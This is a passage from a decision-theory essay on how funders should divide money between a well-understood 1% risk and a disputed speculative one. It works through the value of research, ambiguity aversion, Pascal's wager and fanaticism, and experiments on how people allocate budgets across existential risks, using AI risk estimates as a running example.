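B gets nothing once its probability falls below about 1 in 10,000, because the first unit spent on B would then do less good than the hundredth spent on A. Whether B falls below that threshold can depend on how the funder combines expert estimates. If one expert says 10% and nine say one in a million, the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 310,000. A funder who uses that figure spends nothing on B, while one who uses the simple average gives B half the money.

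These splits also depend on how quickly the good projects run out. If every unit did as much good as the first, a funder who put both risks at 1% wouldn't care how she divided the money, and with even the slightest discount she would give all of it to A.

### What it is worth to find out

Now suppose that a study could settle whether B is real before the funder spends anything else. To see what it is worth, measure the benefits in multiples of A's 1%. Without the study, she splits the money evenly and gets

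$$\ln 51 + \ln 51 \approx 7.86.$$

With the study, there is a 90% chance of learning that B isn't real. She then spends all 100 on A and gets $\ln 101$, or 4.62. There is a 10% chance of learning that B is real and ten times as likely as A. In that case she gives B about 92 and A about 8, and gets

$$\ln 9.27 + 10 \ln 92.7 \approx 47.5.$$

If the study is free, she can expect

$$0.9 \times 4.62 + 0.1 \times 47.5 \approx 8.91.$$

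The funder has to pay for the study out of the same budget. If it costs 41, she has 59 left and can expect 7.87, which is slightly better than having 100 and no study. If it costs 42, she can expect 7.84, which is worse. The value of information is therefore about 41, so she should be willing to spend up to about two-fifths of her budget to find out whether B is real. The study is worth this much because an even split is wrong either way. She wastes half her money if B isn't real and spends far too little on B if it is.

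The study can also be worth a lot to someone who doubts that B is real. Suppose a funder puts the risk from B at 0.1% because she sees only a 1% chance that it is a 10% risk. She would give B 8, but she should pay up to about 24 for the study. So a funder who wants to give B half the money and one who wants to give it a twelfth should both be willing to pay 20 to find out who is right. If she were sure that B was a 0.1% risk, she would learn nothing from the study and shouldn't pay for it.

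Real studies rarely settle a question like this. If a study has a 90% chance of giving the right answer whether or not B is real, an alarming result raises the chance that B is real to 50%, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 1%. The study is then worth up to 26. At 70% accuracy it is worth less than 7, and at 50% it is worth nothing, because its result is no more informative than a coin toss. Research on whether AI could destroy humanity is probably closer to the low end of this range, because the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 project found few questions that could settle their dispute by 2030.

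A deadline also reduces the study's value. If the funder has to spend half of her remaining money before the answer arrives, a perfectly reliable study is worth up to about 30. If there is an even chance that the answer will arrive too late to use, the study is worth up to about 23. If she would have to hold back all her money until the answer came, and having less time to prepare would make that money more than 41% less effective, she should split it now, even if the study is free.

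*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest on AI forecasts, recommends that funders spend significantly more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. It draws on a survey of 42 people about a six-step argument that out-of-control AI could cause a catastrophe. Because every step has to hold, a low probability at any one of them makes the whole risk low, so worlds with little danger are more common than the average suggests. The essay's best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, but simply multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%, so the estimate depends heavily on how one combines the answers. The recommendation holds with either number, provided that the risk could be much higher or lower than people think and that research can show which. The essay suggests starting with how likely it is that AI systems will be easy to make safe.

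### Disliking unknown odds

Someone can accept that both risks come to 1% and still treat them differently because she dislikes unknown odds. This preference for known probabilities is called *ambiguity aversion*. In the standard example, one urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on, and no single probability can explain this. If you prefer it when you bet on red, you must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the second urn. If you also prefer it when you bet on black, you must think the same about black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

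The philosopher Lara Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a popular way to model this. A person who can't settle on one probability considers a range of them. She works out an option's expected value under each, and then values the option at

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{lowest expected value} + \alpha \times \text{highest expected value}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, she is averse to ambiguity. If it is zero, she looks only at the worst case.

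Suppose the funder has no idea how likely B is to be real and looks only at the worst case. If she cares about how things turn out for the world, the worst case is that B is real, so she treats it as a 10% risk and gives it about 92. If she cares about how much good her own money does, the worst case is that B isn't real and she has wasted whatever she spent on it, so she gives B nothing.

A milder aversion to ambiguity can also raise or lower B's share, depending on what she worries about. Suppose she thinks the chance that B is real is between 0% and 20%, which puts B's probability between 0% and 2%, and $\alpha$ is 0.25. If she worries about the world, she gives three-quarters of the weight to 2% and acts as if B were a 1.5% risk, so B gets 60. If she worries about wasted effort, she gives three-quarters of the weight to 0% and acts as if B were a 0.5% risk, so B gets 33.

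In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that worrying about wasted effort in this way conflicts with pure benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. They imagine two people, Bussaba and Rochana, who each choose one of the two urns. Somebody will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. Say that a win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown one.

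If Bussaba thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60%, that urn saves between 4.4 and 6.6 lives on average, while the known urn saves 5. With an $\alpha$ of 0.25 she values the unknown urn at 4.95 and chooses the known one. Rochana reasons the same way. Exactly one of them wins if both choose the same urn, so together they save 10 lives, when they would have been certain to save 11 if both had chosen the unknown urn.

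Foundations could make the same mistake. If each wants to be confident that its own grants do good, they may all avoid long shots, even if the group could be nearly certain that some would succeed.

Risk aversion about one's own contribution can lead even a single donor astray. Suppose that if you do nothing, the world will contain 10 units of good if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. You can choose between two projects:

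| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Project 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Project 2 | 10 | 22 |

Project 2 is better for the world, because both projects have a 50% chance of leaving it with 10, and otherwise project 1 leaves it with 20 and project 2 with 22. But project 1 always adds 10, while project 2 adds either nothing or 22. A donor who badly wants to be sure of having helped may therefore choose project 1.

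Greaves and colleagues don't say that such a donor is immoral. Perhaps she wants a meaningful life, and making a difference is part of that. This seems a fair basis for spending her own money, but a much weaker one for foundation staff or government officials, who spend other people's money.

### When nobody knows whether the money will help

Buchak compares three programmes that each add one unit of good on average. A health programme adds about one unit in all normal circumstances. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of losing 100 units by one percentage point. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a plan to settle Mars, raises the chance of gaining 100 units by one percentage point.

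People who care more about bad outcomes than good ones prefer the insurance, then the health programme, then the lottery ticket, and people who like risk have the opposite order. Neither group puts the health programme first, although it is the safest way to do some good. It comes first only for people who dislike ambiguity. If the insurance might lower the chance of disaster by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 points, someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.25 values it at

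$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1.5 = 0.75$$

units, compared with one unit for the health programme. Someone who dislikes both risk and ambiguity could choose either, depending on which she dislikes more.

The funder who gives B 92 because she fears the worst for the world doesn't contradict this, because she and Buchak's donor are uncertain about different things. Buchak's donor knows how likely the disaster is but not how much the programme would help, so her uncertainty is about $f$. The funder doesn't know how likely B is but assumes that money spent on B will help if it is real, so her uncertainty is about $p$. If the money might be useless even when B is real, a funder who looks only at the worst case will give B nothing, whether she cares about the world or about her own contribution. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours a speculative risk only when people know more about how to reduce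 it than about how large it is. That might be true of engineered pandemics, because better masks and air filters would help against many pathogens, but it is harder to believe about AI.

### A disputed 1% and Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in some arguments about extinction. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it would prevent all future lives, avoiding it should always be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is. They think the problem remains even if we count only people alive today, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

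A 1% risk is too large for the comparison with Pascal, which applies to tiny probabilities of vast losses. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives the example of a doctor who tells you that donating bone marrow to save a stranger carries a 1.6% chance of killing you. You would think very hard before agreeing. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is alarming even without counting future generations.

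A 1% risk doesn't automatically justify drastic measures. In the worked example, it gets only half the budget, because there is another risk to deal with and because the best projects run out. Whether to stop AI development depends on how much that would reduce the danger and what would be lost by stopping.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody has shown the risk is 1%. That is a reason to lower the estimate or do more research, but it is a different objection from calling the reasoning a Pascal's wager. If a funder lowers B's probability to one in a billion, the expected loss is eight lives and she gives B nothing. Under Pascal's argument, she would have to keep funding B however low the probability went.

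A probability may also seem tiny because it is one person's chance of preventing a disaster instead of the chance that the disaster happens. Greaves and colleagues imagine a donor named Evie, who has $1,000 and perhaps a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of preventing extinction with it. Evie might prefer to ignore chances that small. But suppose a million people could each give $1,000, and the combined billion dollars would lower a 1% risk of extinction to 0.9%. Each gift would lower the risk by one in a billion on average. If all the donors ignored such small chances, they would leave humanity with an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction, or an expected loss of 8 million lives.

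### Tiny chances of vast value

Cases where the probability really is tiny remain hard. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case where you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers your chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance that it works is below one in $10^{21}$, so you will almost certainly die that night.

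Each trade looked like a good one, and yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for comparing such gambles has to accept one of three unwelcome conclusions:

- A *reckless* theory recommends all the trades. It says that for any good thing you could have for certain, an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough would be better.
- A *timid* theory allows you to refuse one of the trades. At some point, it lets you turn down any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a slight drop in the chance of winning.
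- A *non-transitive* theory denies that if one ticket is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first must be better than the third. It can approve of every trade and still rank the first ticket above the last.

Recklessness implies that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, beats every finite one, as in Pascal's wager. It also conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is clearly better than another. Timidity tends to require extreme caution, and it can make your best choice depend on what happened in distant parts of the universe that you can't affect. Timid theories still recommend some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas argue that being unsure which theory is right doesn't avoid the problem if you handle that uncertainty with expected values, because giving recklessness any credence at all then leads you to act recklessly.

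Philosophers also call recklessness *fanaticism*, and they disagree about whether to accept it. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines two arguments for it, including Beckstead and Thomas's point about distant events.

The paradox arises only if the number of lives at stake can keep growing. If a funder counts only the eight billion people now alive, she can save at most eight billion lives, and a one-in-$10^{21}$ chance of doing so saves practically none in expectation. If she counts $10^{30}$ future beings, the same chance saves a billion lives in expectation, and her answer to the paradox could decide her whole budget. But a funder who gives risk B half the money because it has a 1% chance of killing everyone alive has relied on neither tiny probabilities nor vast numbers, so she doesn't need to resolve the paradox.

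### How people divide money among several risks

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tests how well people make this kind of decision. Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose it has a 4% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% gives only 3.2%, although the increase is eight times as large in percentage points.

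Elga and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a budget when each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. Let $s_i$ be the chance of surviving risk $i$ with no spending, $a_i$ the increase per dollar, and $v_i$ the money spent. For two risks, the overall chance is

$$(s_1 + a_1v_1)(s_2 + a_2v_2) = a_1a_2\left(\frac{s_1}{a_1}+v_1\right)\left(\frac{s_2}{a_2}+v_2\right).$$

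The budget fixes the sum of the two brackets, so their product is largest when they are equal. The risk with the lower $s_i/a_i$ should therefore get more money. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one risk, and spending the whole $100 million on it would add 40 percentage points. It has a 30% chance of surviving the other, and the same money would add 30 points. The two ratios are $50 million and $100 million, so the best split is $75 million for the first risk and $25 million for the second. Humanity then has an 18.75% chance of surviving both, compared with 18% under an even split.

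In the first experiment, 783 Americans played the director of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three risks. They knew how likely each disaster was and how far spending would lower that likelihood. On average, they divided the money too evenly. On a scale of evenness from 0 (all the money goes to one risk) to 1.10 (all three get the same), the best splits averaged 0.83 and the participants' splits averaged 1.03.

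Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce more, but they paid too little attention to how likely humanity was to survive each risk. In a simple model of their choices, they gave the effect of money about 80% of the weight it should have had, and the chance of survival only about 27%. They hadn't just added up the percentage points, because people doing that would have put everything into the risk that money reduced most. The pattern persisted when the researchers presented the task in other ways, with 2,072 participants in all.

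The lesson about multiplication matters much less when risks are small, as they are in most real estimates. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that in one of the study's examples, humanity starts with less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of surviving all three disasters. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when people are likely to survive each risk. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, raising the first chance slightly is worth 10% more than raising the second by the same number of percentage points. If the first chance were 80%, raising it would be worth about 24% more.

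In the worked example, where both risks are 1%, multiplying the chances of survival doesn't change the even split. Even if the funder learned that B was a 10% risk, multiplying would move less than one of her 100 units from A to B. The tendency to divide money too evenly could still matter, since it doesn't depend on the risks being large. People who give B half the money may have compared the probabilities, or they may just like even splits. Elga suggested showing decision makers complete plans, each with its effect on the total risk, so that they don't have to combine the risks in their heads.

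### A private funder

A foundation that can't decide how to treat B can check how badly each split might turn out. The table compares the good each split does with the most good 100 units could have done if the foundation had known the truth.

| Reason for the split | A gets | B gets | If B isn't real | If B is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding wasted effort | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Discounting B to 0.1% | 92 | 8 | 98% | 56% |
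| Expected value | 50 | 50 | 85% | 91% |
| Avoiding the worst outcome | 8 | 92 | 48% | 100% |

Giving B a little is much safer than giving it nothing. Moving 8 units from A to B loses 2% of the achievable good if B isn't real, but raises the result from 10% to 56% if it is. Even a sceptical foundation therefore has a good reason to fund a few projects on B, as long as the first projects are the best ones and would help. If nobody has any idea how to reduce B, the last column is far too optimistic.

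The foundation should also consider what others have spent. Suppose they have already spent 80 on A and nothing on B. A foundation that gives both risks 1% would want each to end up with 90, so it should give 10 to A and 90 to B. A foundation that discounts B to 0.1% would give it about 15. Buchak makes a related point that if everyone else gives to one charity, a donor who wants to avoid risk may do better to give everything to the other, because that balances the donors' combined giving. A foundation that puts most of its money into speculative work may therefore look reckless when it is filling a gap.

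Small donors have too little reason to pay for research. Suppose a donor has one unit, and the other donors will split their 99 units evenly whatever a study finds. She would pay just under half a unit to learn whether B is real, because the answer improves only her own choice. If everyone used the answer, it would be worth about 41 units. Private funders can avoid this problem by sharing the cost of a study and publishing the result.

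### A government

A government can pay for such a study on its own, and it has less reason than a donor to care whose money makes the difference, though its officials may care a lot. Voters can see money wasted on a danger that never appeared but not a disaster that was prevented, so an official who wants to avoid blame will behave like the donor who fears wasted effort and give B nothing. If the officials in charge of every budget do this, nobody prepares for B.

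A government also has to justify its choices to citizens who dispute B's probability, which is easier when a measure helps against both risks. Suppose a shared measure is 70% as effective against each risk as a specialised one. Spending all 100 on it does as much good as spending 70 on specialised measures against each risk. That achieves 92% of the possible good if B isn't real and 99% if it is, so it beats the even split in both cases. A shared measure beats the even split whenever it is more than half as effective against each risk as specialised ones. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, for example, could give early warning of both natural and engineered pandemics.

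Citizens may be more willing to pay than officials expect. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, which found that people consider preventing extinction a priority and think it deserves far more resources. But general support for preventing extinction doesn't show that people would accept a particular estimate for B, or a law based on it. An official who can't persuade them that B is a 1% risk could still ask them to pay for the study of B.
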